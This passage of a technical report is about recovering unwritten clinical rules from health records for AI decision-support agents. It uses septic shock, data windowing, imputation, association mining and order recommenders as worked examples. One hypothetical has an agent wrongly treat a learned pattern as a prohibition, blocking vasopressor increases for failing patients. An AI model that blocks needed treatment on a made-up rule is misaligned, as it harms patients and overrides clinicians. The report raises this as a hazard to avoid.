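# Inferring unwritten clinical guidelines from treatment records for decision-support agents

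## What an unwritten clinical rule is and what treatment records show

Clinical guidelines are published recommendations for diagnosing and treating a condition, usually written by a panel of specialists who have reviewed the research. They cover only part of what clinicians do. Experienced clinicians often make similar decisions about how quickly to wean a patient off a drug, or when to leave a slightly abnormal result alone, without any written instructions to do so. In this report, an unwritten rule is a consistent treatment practice that clinicians follow for the patient's safety or benefit but that is not in any formal guideline. Electronic health records contain traces of such rules, and researchers have tried to recover them by computer for more than two decades.

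That work has a new use in decision-support agents, which are AI systems that read a patient's record, call tools and propose or prepare clinical actions. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) gathered 557 studies of medical agents published since 2022 and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, stored data and small expert reviews. An agent given only the written guidelines lacks the rules behind much of what a senior clinician does by default, but one that has picked up a false rule from old records could repeat the mistake across a whole hospital.

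### Why written guidelines leave gaps

Much of this research concerns sepsis, for which guidelines leave many questions open. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, define sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection, and report roughly 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Their panel of 69 agreed on 129 statements, which appear with certainty ratings in the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026). Only four are rated high certainty: one against starch-based fluids, one favoring the drug norepinephrine over dopamine, and two limiting the volume and pressure of mechanical breaths in patients with injured lungs. The panel strongly recommends antibiotics within an hour for septic shock, though it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

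The evidence behind other guidelines is no stronger. For children with sepsis, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign international guidelines for the management of sepsis* (Weiss, Peters and colleagues, 2026) bases only three recommendations on evidence of high or moderate certainty and makes no recommendation on 22 questions. Cardiology has many more large trials, yet *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* reports that 14.1% of nearly 11,000 recommendations had the top level of evidence and 46.0% had the lowest, which is expert opinion.

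Panels can still write recommendations when the evidence is weak, but those recommendations are usually less binding. Most of the sepsis statements are "conditional", meaning that clinicians should follow them for most patients but weigh circumstances, resources and the patient's wishes. Hallie Prescott, who co-chaired the panel, estimated in the Society of Critical Care Medicine's podcast episode *SCCMPod-565 CCM* (2026) that a conditional recommendation applies "maybe two thirds of the time" and a strong one to about 95% of patients. In the remaining third of cases, the guideline leaves the grounds for the decision to the clinician, and unwritten rules have the most scope to influence care.

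Panels sometimes publish what their members do when evidence is lacking. Prescott and colleagues call these "in our practice" statements and warn that they are not guidance. One concerns methylene blue, a dye that some clinicians give as a last resort to raise blood pressure. Of the panelists, 69% never or almost never use it, 23% sometimes do, and the rest use it usually or almost always. Their patients' records would presumably show very little use of methylene blue, and a program might infer that clinicians regard it as forbidden. That inference would be wrong, since about three in ten panelists use it at least sometimes.

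The gap is wider for patients with several conditions. More than half of people aged 65 or over in the UK have more than one long-term condition, according to *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions*, but the trials behind guidelines tend to exclude them. Half of the 305 trials in a review cited by *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* excluded more than three-quarters of people with the condition under study. *Clinical decision-making and care pathways for people with multiple long-term conditions* summarises work by Hughes and colleagues, who applied five British single-disease guidelines to two hypothetical patients and found that following such guidelines strictly led to adverse outcomes. No panel can write separate advice for thousands of combinations of disease, so clinicians adapt the existing guidelines to their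 patients.

Toussi, Lamy and colleagues (2009), in *Using data mining techniques to explore physicians' therapeutic decisions when clinical guidelines*, identified gaps in the French guideline for type 2 diabetes. They separated missing rules, where the guideline does not consider the patient's situation, from incomplete ones, where it does but leaves the action vague, such as advising a move from one oral drug to two without naming the pair. They then ran a decision-tree program, which splits patients into smaller groups by their characteristics, on 463 hospital records from 2003 and 2004 and extracted 27 rules for the gaps.

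Some of the recovered rules look like real clinical knowledge. Physicians were prescribing three oral drugs together, which the guideline of the time did not accept as useful but the 2006 version did. Other rules are less convincing. One kept patients who were already taking two drugs on two drugs if their blood sugar was moderately high. It covered 56 of the 59 patients in that group, and could reflect either careful judgment or inertia. Another rule moved patients from three drugs to insulin if their cholesterol was at or below 400 mg/dl. It covered only two patients and is probably due to chance.

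### Mindlines: knowledge that clinicians rarely write down

Gabbay and le May (2004), in *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed "mindlines?"*, watched clinicians at work to study how they fill such gaps. Over two years they observed nine doctors, three nurses and a phlebotomist at a rural practice in the south of England, sat in on meetings, and asked clinicians after consultations why they had acted as they did. They then checked their account at an inner-city practice in the north. They never saw a clinician go through the textbook steps of evidence-based medicine. The clinicians relied instead on what Gabbay and le May called mindlines, "collectively reinforced, internalised tacit guidelines", which came from training, experience, brief reading and, above all, talking with colleagues they trusted.

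One doctor, for example, based the practice's heart failure protocol largely on local hospital guidelines, because she trusted the cardiologist whose team had produced them and assumed that he had consulted all the evidence. Her colleagues argued over whether the protocol was practical, how it fitted their routines and whether it might increase the practice's pay, but they rarely questioned its scientific basis.

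The study covered two well-regarded general practices. Intensive-care teams, who work with monitors and protocols, may rely on mindlines less. Mindlines are also broader than unwritten rules, because they can serve convenience, income or reputation as well as the patient. *10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015) reviewed 340 publications and found few that tried to establish what the mindlines on a given topic were. One that did came from Tanzania, where clinicians overdiagnosed malaria. They shared the beliefs that malaria is easier to diagnose than the alternatives, that patients accept it more readily, and that missing it is indefensible. A program run on those clinics' records might well find a strong and stable pattern, but following it would harm patients with other diseases. Wieringa and Greenhalgh note that Gabbay and le May themselves worried that mindlines can spread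 "collective folly".

Asking clinicians to state their rules is of limited help. In *Applying evidence-based medicine in general practice*, researchers showed doctors video of their own consultations, and many struggled to recall what they had considered when deciding what to do. Older and more experienced doctors struggled more often. There may not always be a fixed rule to recall. A general practitioner quoted in *How Knowledge Is Constructed and Exchanged in Virtual Communities of Physicians* describes mindlines as diffuse influences that bend and vary from day to day.

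### What a health record contains and omits

An electronic health record stores orders, the doses that nurses gave, vital signs, laboratory values and free-text notes. It also stores diagnosis codes, many of which exist for billing. Research on intensive care depends heavily on MIMIC, a family of public databases of records from one Boston hospital. A pattern in MIMIC may therefore be a custom of that hospital.

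The largest omission from treatment records is the clinician's reasons. Toussi and colleagues used a diabetes database with 125 attributes per patient, including age, consulting physician, weight, smoking, kidney function, and past and current treatments, but they list none for why a physician chose one drug over another. The record shows what the clinician ordered, but usually not the options they considered and rejected.

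Treatment records also capture bedside impressions poorly. The sepsis panel wants clinicians to recognise unstable shock by physical examination, from signs such as mottled skin and an ashen appearance, but the record includes these signs only if somebody writes them down. The same is true of many goals-of-care conversations, in which patients or their families decide how much treatment they want. A note may mention the outcome in half a sentence, and a program that reads only numbers will miss it.

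### States, actions and a running example

Most methods for recovering rules translate the record into a small set of terms:

- The **state**, sₜ, is the recorded condition of a patient at time t, such as blood pressure, heart rate and recent laboratory values.
- The **action**, aₜ, is the treatment given at that time, such as a drug dose.
- A **policy**, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s.
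- The **behavior policy**, μ(a | s), is the same probability for the clinicians who produced the records.
- The **reward**, r(s, a), is a number that scores a state, an outcome or the treatment given on the way to it. A policy tries to collect as much of it as possible over time.
- A **constraint** is a set F of forbidden combinations: a policy that respects it has π(a | s) = 0 whenever (s, a) is in F, however large the reward.

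The running example is septic shock, the form of sepsis in which the circulation also fails and the risk of death is higher. Clinicians give fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing blood vessels. Norepinephrine is the usual first choice, and the Society of Critical Care Medicine guideline suggests adding vasopressin if the norepinephrine dose keeps rising. Clinicians adjust the dose to keep mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, near 65 mm Hg. They also measure lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen or the body clears it too slowly. The guideline panel suggests repeating this measurement to guide resuscitation.

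Suppose that in a set of records the vasopressor dose falls as lactate rises. A hypothetical patient might receive 0.30 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute in the morning, with a lactate of 2.5 mmol/L, and 0.10 micrograms in the evening, with a lactate of 5. None of the 129 statements recommends this. A rising lactate often means that the circulation is getting worse, so one might expect the dose to rise.

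### Four readings of one pattern

Suppose an agent has learned this pattern and is given a new patient with a lactate of 5 mmol/L and a mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg, which is 10 mmHg below the target. What the agent should do depends on what the pattern represents.

The pattern may be a habit: perhaps the unit lowers vasopressor doses on the evening round and nobody there has a view about lactate. The agent can then predict the order a clinician on this unit is likely to write, and draft the lower dose for them to accept or change. This saves some typing but gives no reason to think the lower dose is good for the patient.

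If the clinicians were trying, for example, to protect the gut and fingers from the constriction that high doses cause, the pattern reflects an objective and belongs in the reward, where it is weighted against other aims. With the pressure at 55, the agent might then raise the dose because low pressure has become more dangerous than constriction, or it might propose vasopressin to keep the norepinephrine dose low.

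If the rule is read as a prohibition, clinicians treat high doses as off limits when lactate is high. The agent then blocks a dose increase, or raises an alarm when somebody orders one, however low the blood pressure falls. This is probably the most dangerous reading to adopt by mistake, because the agent would withhold a drug from the patients whose circulation is failing fastest.

The pattern may instead be a recording artifact, not the result of a judgment about lactate and dose. Mismatched timestamps or an unrecorded decision to withdraw life support could create it. If the pattern is an artifact, the agent should discard it and, unless the patient has declined further treatment, follow the written target, which for this patient points to a higher dose.

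All four readings fit the same table of states and doses. A habit is μ itself. An objective is a reward r under which μ looks close to the best available policy, and a prohibition is a set F on which μ is zero or nearly so. With an artifact, either the μ that a program estimates from the record differs from what the clinicians did, or the recorded state omits a fact they acted on. More records of the same kind make the estimate of μ more precise, but they do not by themselves show which reading is right. The readings can also overlap, as when a habit began as a sensible prohibition whose origin everyone has forgotten.

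Other evidence can sometimes distinguish a habit, an objective, a prohibition and an artifact. Examples include a hospital with different routines, a note that gives a reason, or a group of patients for whom an objective and a prohibition would call for different doses. For every method of recovering unwritten rules, the question is when treatment records, with or without such evidence, are enough to tell these four apart.

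## Turning a patient chart into states, actions and time steps

Researchers can introduce artifacts while preparing the data. An intensive-care chart is an irregular list of timed entries, such as a blood pressure every few minutes, a lactate when somebody orders one, or a change in a drug rate at 13:20. Most methods for recovering rules need a table with one row for each patient at each time step and separate columns for the state and the action.

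Sepsis researchers tend to build this table the same way. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026), for instance, uses four-hour windows, describes the patient in each window with 48 numbers, and sorts treatment into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) traces the popularity of the four-hour window to the AI Clinician, a 2018 system for sepsis treatment. Ten of the 13 sepsis studies it lists used only four-hour windows.

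### Choosing patients and cutting up their stays

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) used diagnosis codes to select 6,224 patients with sepsis. A diagnosis code covers the whole admission and does not date the infection, so treatment for bleeding on the first day can be counted as treatment for sepsis. Sun and Tang instead estimated when each patient's sepsis began and kept data from up to 28 hours before that point to 52 hours after.

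Many patients leave intensive care before the period covered by the data ends. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) used MIMIC data that ran to 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. About 72% of the patients had incomplete treatment records, mostly because they left intensive care early. The later rows therefore describe patients whom doctors judged too ill to leave, and a treatment rule inferred from hour 40 may hold only for them.

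Within each window, researchers usually average the measurements. A patient whose mean arterial pressure is 50 mmHg for one hour and 70 for three has an average of 65, which is on target, so the average hides the hour of low pressure. Summarizing treatments also loses detail. Sun and Tang add up the fluids in a window but keep only the highest vasopressor dose, so if nurses wean a patient from 0.30 to 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute during the window, the recorded dose is 0.30.

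### Filling the gaps

Even after this averaging, much of the table is empty. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, examined hourly records of 40,336 intensive-care patients from two American hospital systems and found that 71.9% of the values were missing. For 25 of the 26 laboratory tests, more than 90% of patient-hours had no result.

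Many programs cannot accept missing values, so researchers fill them in, a step known as imputation, often by carrying the last value forward. Suppose a patient's lactate is 2.5 mmol/L at 06:00 and nobody repeats the test until 18:00, when it is 5. Every window in between gets a lactate of 2.5, which makes the patient look stable. If a doctor raised the norepinephrine at 14:00 because the patient's skin had become mottled, the table shows a dose increase with no apparent cause.

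The assumption that unmeasured patients are stable is partly true. *Missingness as Stability* (Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2019) studied 8,983 intensive-care patients on heparin, a drug that slows clotting. When doctors had not ordered a related clotting test, the main clotting time changed by a median of 27 seconds between the measurements before and after that point, compared with 35 seconds when they had. But 27 seconds is still a large change when the target range is 40 to 80 seconds.

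Before a patient's first measurement, there is no earlier value to carry forward. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) fills these blanks with the median for the whole dataset. Bovenzi and colleagues used a table of "normal" values recommended by physicians, which treats a missing test as a reassuring result. This can produce the running example, in which the norepinephrine dose falls as lactate rises. A patient arrives in shock and gets a high dose before the laboratory has processed any blood, so the filled-in data pair that dose with a normal lactate. By the time a real result of 5 comes back, the patient's blood pressure has recovered and the nurse has lowered the dose. The recorded lactate therefore rises as the dose falls, even though nobody at the bedside based the dose on lactate.

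One remedy is to tell the program which values are guesses. Fleming and colleagues added a flag for each filled value, and the estimated performance of the learned policy improved on all four of their measures, though not significantly. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, also let old values fade. In simplified form, their filled value is

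x̂ = ξ · x_last + (1 − ξ) · x_mean,

where x_last is the patient's last result, x_mean is the average for that test across the data, and the weight ξ can shrink toward zero as the last result ages. This avoids treating a twelve-hour-old lactate as fresh, but the average is also a guess. The flags bring a complication of their own, because doctors order more tests when they are worried, and a program can learn from the worry instead of the result.

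The filling method can matter a great deal for individual patients. Siddappa and colleagues trained the same sepsis-prediction program on tables filled in nine ways, and had each version flag the 10% of patients it rated at highest risk. Carrying values forward gave the most accurate predictions, but about four in ten of the patients it flagged differed from those flagged under any other method. Their program predicted sepsis, but a program that learns treatment rules starts from the same kind of filled table.

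### Grouping patients and doses

Some methods also need a limited number of states. Bovenzi and colleagues used k-means clustering to sort patients into 200 groups with similar measurements. They removed groups with fewer than ten members because their learning method had picked out implausible ones. That was probably sensible, but safety rules often concern rare situations, so removing small groups could also remove a real prohibition.

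Large groups can also cause problems. Suppose one group contains two kinds of patient, A and B, who look the same on the chosen measurements. Clinicians gave a high vasopressor dose to 90% of A and 10% of B because they saw something at the bedside that isn't in the table. A researcher wants to estimate what would happen if everyone in the group got the high dose. Most of the patients who got it were A, so their survival is weak evidence of how B patients would do.

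Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when such merging is harmless. For a single decision, they define the weight

w(h, a) = π(a | h) / μ(a | h),

where h is the patient's full history, π is the policy under evaluation and μ is the behavior policy. The data are guaranteed to settle the policy's value only if, for each action, this weight is the same for every history in a group. Here the weights for the high dose are 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for A and 1/0.1, or 10, for B. No number of extra records in the same format can repair the loss.

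Researchers simplify doses in a similar way. Sun and Tang sort vasopressor doses into five levels: zero, below 0.08, 0.08 to 0.20, 0.20 to 0.45, and 0.45 or more. A cut from 0.40 to 0.22 is therefore not recorded, while a cut from 0.21 to 0.19 counts as a change of treatment. Other researchers divide the nonzero doses into quarters, so a "high" dose is one in the top quarter for that dataset. Bovenzi and colleagues recorded only the type of treatment, so their table could not include a rule about lowering a dose.

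### When the row gets cause and effect wrong

Each row should pair what clinicians knew with what they did next. Fixed time windows often break that order, a problem called temporal misalignment. For example, a hypothetical patient's blood pressure averages 68 mmHg from 04:00 to 08:00, then reads 54 at both 08:30 and 09:30. A nurse starts norepinephrine at 10:00, and the pressure reads 70 at 10:30 and 74 at 11:30. The average for 08:00 to 12:00 is 63, which combines readings from before and after the drug was started.

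| How the row is built | Pressure in the state | Apparent rule |
|---|---|---|
| State and action from the same window | 63 | Start norepinephrine just below the target of 65 |
| State from the previous window | 68 | Start norepinephrine above the target |
| State from readings before 10:00 in the same window | 54 | Start norepinephrine when pressure is well below target |

In the same-window row, the pressure already reflects the drug's effect, so the better a patient responds, the healthier they appear to have been when treatment started. The state contains information from after the decision, which is called look-ahead bias.

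Sun and Tang avoid it by pairing each state with the treatment in the next window, following Tang and colleagues' *Off by a Beat* (2025). But this can cause the opposite error. In the example, the fall to 54 now belongs to the state after norepinephrine, so the drug appears to have lowered the pressure from 68 to 63.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this reversal happens. In MIMIC records of 12,238 patients on insulin infusions, they found about 41,000 cases in which an abnormal glucose reading preceded a matching change in the insulin rate. The median delay was 14 minutes for high readings and 8 minutes for low ones. These delays were so short that more than 70% of the pairs fell within a single window, and the shifted table therefore placed the reading after the change it had prompted.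 The problem was already common with one-hour windows and became more common with longer ones.

The running example can also arise this way. Suppose a patient's lactate is 2.5 in the morning and 5 at 13:00. The doctor raises norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.30 at 13:20, the patient improves, and a nurse returns the dose to 0.10 at 15:45. With four-hour windows and a shifted pairing, the row with a lactate of 2.5 gets a dose of 0.30, and the row with a lactate of 5 gets 0.10. The doctor raised the dose because of the lactate, but the table pairs the higher lactate with the lower dose.

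Frost and colleagues then tested how such tables affect a learned policy, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. A trained program acted as the clinician and adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They trained three learning methods on the original records and on versions binned into ten-minute, two-hour and four-hour steps, pairing states with later actions in the binned versions. Every policy learned from four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies learned from the original timings. An evaluation that used only the binned records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's for policies that in fact did no better or did worse.

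The random intervals may exaggerate the damage. Real clinicians act faster when a patient deteriorates, but Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated clinicians did not. Still, 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed had used the practice they tested, resampling data into regular steps.

### Does a shorter window help?

Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on sepsis records from MIMIC. A longer window also drops the shortest stays, changes what a given volume of fluid means and alters the test data. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same 18,377 stays throughout, scaled the fluid levels to the window length and tested each policy on data cut at all four sizes. To test an eight-hour policy on hourly data, they repeated its action for eight hours. To test an hourly policy on eight-hour data, they repeated its first action eight times, added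 up the fluids and took the highest vasopressor level.

With survival scored as 100 and death as 0, the clinicians scored 94.1. On hourly test data, policies learned from one-hour, two-hour and eight-hour windows had estimated scores of 95.8, 96.3 and 93.3, respectively. The four-hour policy had the highest estimated score, 97.6, but that estimate was based on the equivalent of only about 26 patient stays. On four-hour test data, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9.

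Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall. The evidence is fairly weak, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the ranking changed when they replaced their fixed model of clinicians' behavior with a neural network. Requiring stays of at least eight hours also removed the patients who died or left soonest, and only 5.9% of the remaining stays ended in death. The evidence that window length affects what a program learns is clearer. Lu and colleagues, whose earlier work Sun and Tang cite, found that moving to one-hour steps significantly altered the learned policy.

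### Building the table around real decisions

Researchers can also set time steps by clinical events instead of fixed windows. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) built a dataset of 376,310 decisions about insulin infusions for 12,209 intensive-care patients in MIMIC. They placed a decision at every recorded glucose check, because that is when a clinician would be most likely to ask a program for advice. The state is a list of up to 400 earlier events, each with its own time and value, so the values don't need to be averaged.

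To label the action, Frost and Harris look at the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the check to 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next check if that comes sooner. A change of less than 0.25 units per hour counts as "maintain," a drop to almost nothing as "stop," and any other adjustment as "change." They exclude changes of more than 5.5 units per hour as outliers.

The "maintain" label is useful because many unwritten rules concern leaving something alone. In an ordinary windowed table, an unchanged dose looks the same whether a nurse checked the glucose and kept the rate or nobody looked. The label is still imperfect, because a check does not prove that anyone reconsidered the insulin, and a change made 40 minutes later can count as "maintain." When Frost and Harris trained a program to imitate the clinicians, it predicted "maintain" less well than any other action. They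 suggest that clinicians differ more over when to do nothing, but noise in the label could also explain this.

Irregular timing also requires a different way of discounting future rewards. Learning programs usually multiply future rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, at each step. Frost and Harris use γ^η, where η is the number of minutes until the next decision, so a two-hour gap reduces the weight of later rewards more than a ten-minute one. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already proposed learning methods for decisions at variable times in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*. Frost and Harris found that fixed and time-based discounting led to different policies from identical inputs and labels.

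This design would be harder to apply to vasopressors. Glucose checks are separate events, but a bedside monitor measures blood pressure almost continuously, so no single reading marks when someone considered the dose.

### What a study needs to disclose

Before anyone can interpret a recovered rule, they need to know:

- how the researchers chose the patients, and how many left or died before the study period ended
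- the window length, and whether each column holds an average, a total, a maximum or the latest value
- how many values in the rule's columns are filled in, by what method, and whether the program could tell
- how the researchers grouped states, which groups they removed, and the dose boundaries in ordinary units
- the clock times behind the state and action in a row, and whether any measurement could postdate the treatment
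- what counts as a decision to do nothing

With the original timestamps, a researcher can also check the rule directly. In the running example, the researcher would find each lactate result of 5 or more, note when it reached the clinicians, and count how often they lowered the norepinephrine in the next hour. If they rarely did, the rule probably came from how the researchers built the table.

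## Mining orders and events for common practice

The simplest way to look for unwritten rules is association mining, which counts how often orders appear together in patients' records and picks out those that do so more often than chance would predict. Online shops use the same technique to produce "customers who bought this also bought" lists. It requires no reward function or theory of why clinicians act as they do, and it produces a list that clinicians can read.

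### From counts to suggestions

For any two orders, A and B, the program counts the patients who had both, only A, only B, or neither. It then computes two numbers:

confidence(A → B) = P(B | A)

lift(A → B) = P(B | A) / P(B)

Confidence is the share of patients with A who also had B. Lift divides that share by the share of all patients who had B. A lift of 1 means that patients with A were as likely to have B as patients overall, and a lift below 1 means that they were less likely.

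Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions, and 500 of them include an order for norepinephrine.

| Other order | All 10,000 admissions | The 500 with norepinephrine | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 9,500 | 490 | 98% | 1.03 |
| Vasopressin | 200 | 150 | 30% | 15 |
| A rare antidote | 2 | 2 | 0.4% | 20 |

The blood count has the highest confidence, but nearly every patient in the hospital gets one, so it isn't distinctive of patients on norepinephrine. Only 30% of the norepinephrine patients get vasopressin, but that is 15 times the hospital-wide rate, so the pair reflects something specific about treating shock. This practice is also written down, since the sepsis guideline suggests it. The antidote has the highest lift, but only two patients received it, so the association could easily be chance.

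Lift is also the same in both directions, so it does not show which order came first. *Would you like to add a weight after this blood pressure, doctor?* (2018), which mined primary care screening records, notes that the arrow in an association rule means co-occurrence, not causation.

### An order recommender and how quickly it ages

Jonathan Chen and colleagues at Stanford built *OrderRex*, a tool that suggests orders based on associations in hospital records. They counted associations among the 1,500 or so most common items in one year of records, which covered more than 18,000 patients and 5.4 million orders, laboratory results and diagnosis codes.

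In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016) then asked how long such patterns stay useful. They counted pairs of items that occurred within 24 hours of each other, using records from different years. They ignored items that appeared fewer than 256 times, which removed about 89% of the item types but only 5% of the entries. For each admission in 2013, their program used the first four hours of the record to rank the orders likely to follow. They compared this list with what clinicians ordered over the next 24 hours.

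They ranked orders by confidence, to find those most likely to come next, and by a statistical test of association, to find the distinctive ones. Because the test accounts for the number of patients, it would rank vasopressin well above the rare antidote.

| Training years | Patients | Top-ten suggestions that clinicians ordered (ranked by confidence) | Actual orders found in the top ten, with extra credit for uncommon ones (ranked by the test) |
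|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10,727 | 29.8% | 2.4% |
| 2012 | 12,503 | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| 2009–2012 | 34,812 | 35.4% | 12.2% |

Adding three older years of data nearly tripled the number of patients but made the predictions slightly worse. In a follow-up analysis, the older data helped only when the program halved a record's weight for about every four months of its age. Even the patterns from 2009 predicted orders better than the hospital's order sets, which are bundles of orders that its staff had written by hand.

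The loss was much larger for uncommon, specific orders, where many unwritten rules are likely to be found. For pneumonia, the distinctive orders in 2009, during the H1N1 flu pandemic, included virus tests, isolation and the antiviral drug oseltamivir. By 2012, antibiotics topped the list instead. A program trained only on the 2009 records would have kept suggesting the pandemic orders after the pandemic ended. Orders for chemotherapy admissions, which follow planned protocols, changed much less. Staff turnover may also have contributed, since roughly a third of the clinicians placing orders each year had placed none the year before.

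Some of the changes were administrative. The hospital replaced one test for respiratory viruses with another, and Chen and colleagues point out that the two never appear together for a single patient. Their lift is therefore zero, as it would be if combining them were strictly prohibited, but here the zero is a recording artifact. Real prohibitions are also hard to find with this tool because its list of distinctive orders includes only those that appear together more often than expected. A rule such as "never give B with A" would not show up on it.

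### Whether it matters whose orders the program learns from

If common practice is sometimes poor, one remedy is to learn only from the best clinicians. Chen's group tested this with records from 2010 to 2013. They compared the actual and expected 30-day mortality rates of patients for each of 1,822 clinicians, and identified 397 clinicians with unusually low mortality and 110 with unusually high mortality. They trained one recommender on 1,046 patients of the low-mortality clinicians and another on 5,230 patients of clinicians regardless of their mortality rates.

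The researchers scored each recommender by the chance that it would rank an order that guidelines support above one that they don't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Across six common diagnoses, the recommender trained on all clinicians scored 0.86 to 0.91, the one trained on clinicians with low patient mortality scored 0.79 to 0.84, and the hospital's order sets scored 0.65 to 0.77. The three ranked the same way when the researchers tested them on patients who had done better than expected.

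This does not show that the average clinician is as good as the best. The recommender trained on all clinicians used data from five times as many patients, which may explain why it did better. The low-mortality group's lower death rate may also be partly due to luck, or to skills that don't appear in a list of orders, such as noticing early that a patient is getting worse.

The guideline comparison would also penalize a recommender for learning a good practice that the low-mortality clinicians shared but no guideline mentions. The study gives reassuring evidence that a crowd's orders agree with written advice, but little evidence about the crowd's other practices.

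*Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) has the same limitation. It compared hospital teams that include trainees with services run by fully qualified doctors alone. Practice varied somewhat, but the top suggestions were similar, and the researchers again checked those suggestions against guidelines.

Klann, Szolovits and colleagues (2013), in *Decision support from local data*, use Condorcet's jury theorem to argue for trusting the crowd. Under the theorem, if the members of a group vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority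 in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Clinicians also do not make decisions independently. Klann and colleagues list colleagues, approved drug lists, available equipment and local culture as influences. The records of a hundred doctors who share a mindline may therefore provide only as much evidence as those of a few independent doctors. If the doctors share a mistake, adding more of their records will make it look better supported.

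### Menus that change with each order

Counting pairs can also link two items only because both are related to a third. Suppose patients on norepinephrine usually have a tube in an artery to measure their blood pressure, and clinicians take frequent blood samples from anyone who has such a tube. A program that counts pairs will link norepinephrine to blood samples, even if the drug makes no difference to how often blood is taken once the tube is accounted for.

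Klann and colleagues used Bayesian networks to suggest orders. In these diagrams, each order or diagnosis is a node, and each link represents a dependence between two nodes. Their program learns from past records which links to draw and stores the probability of each order given the nodes that point to it. When a clinician places an order, the program updates all the other probabilities and puts the most likely next order at the top of a menu.

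Researchers built four networks of 50 nodes each from 11,344 patient visits, covering pregnancy, back pain in the emergency department, high blood pressure in an urgent-visit clinic, and intensive care. They then replayed past visits and recorded each order's position on the networks' ranked menu of orders just before a clinician placed it. The average position ranged from 3.9 for pregnancy to 5.8 for back pain. A simpler menu, ranked by how often each order accompanied the main diagnosis, did about as well for the most common orders but much worse for rarer ones.

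Accuracy varied widely between orders. In intensive care, the network predicted ventilator adjustments well but physical restraints poorly. The use of restraints probably depends on how agitated a patient is, but the network contained only orders and diagnoses. It therefore could not have represented the running example, in which the vasopressor dose falls as lactate rises. Klann and colleagues intended the networks as drafts for experts to edit.

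### Rules that refer to earlier hours

Rules about a patient's changing condition need a more expressive language. *Elicitation of probabilistic logic rules from medical records* (Skinner, Raman and colleagues, 2019) uses relational logic, in which a rule can include conditions about other moments in the same patient's record, such as "the breathing rate fell in the previous hour." The study covered 141 children at a Dallas hospital who had survived treatment on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The data were hourly values for seven measurements, each sorted into five bands.

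The program learned 20 small decision trees for each action, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Every path through a tree is a rule with a weight. The program adds the weights that apply to a patient and converts the total, x, into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). One rule for raising blood pressure applied to children whose mean arterial pressure was between 60 and 70 mmHg and who met several other conditions. Its weight was 0.821 if the heart rate was also above 130 and the breathing rate had just fallen, and 0.069 otherwise. Skinner and colleagues consider this clinically reasonable because a fast heart rate and a falling breathing rate are both signs of severe illness.

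Skinner and colleagues had no record of what the physicians did. They inferred an action whenever a measurement moved by at least two bands between consecutive readings, so if a child's pressure rose from 65 to 85, they treated the rise as the physician's decision. They acknowledge that the child might have been recovering instead.

The bands can also create patterns. The band above 70 to 80 is the highest, so a child who starts in it can never count as having had their pressure raised. Another rule gave a low weight, 0.112, to all children outside the 60 to 70 band, and some of that difference may come from how the researchers drew the bands.

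### Fitting rules to event times

Temporal logic rule learning works directly with timestamped events instead of hourly rows. Its candidate rules have the form "A before B leads to C." *Interpretable Hybrid-Rule Temporal Point Processes* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines "A before B" as A happening earlier than B by more than a small tolerance, and "A equal B" as the two times falling within that tolerance.

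Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Logic Rule Learning for Temporal Point Processes*, give each rule f a weight, w_f, and model the rate at which C occurs at time t as

λ(t) = exp(b₀ + Σ w_f φ_f(t)),

where b₀ sets the baseline rate and φ_f(t), in the simplest case, is the number of times that earlier events have matched the rule. Suppose C is the start of norepinephrine, the baseline rate is 0.02 per hour, and the rule "high lactate before low blood pressure" has a weight of 1.1. One match multiplies the rate by e^1.1, or about 3, giving 0.06 per hour.

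The program chooses the weights that make the recorded event times t₁, t₂, … most likely. For a record of length T, that likelihood is

L = [λ(t₁) × λ(t₂) × …] × exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt).

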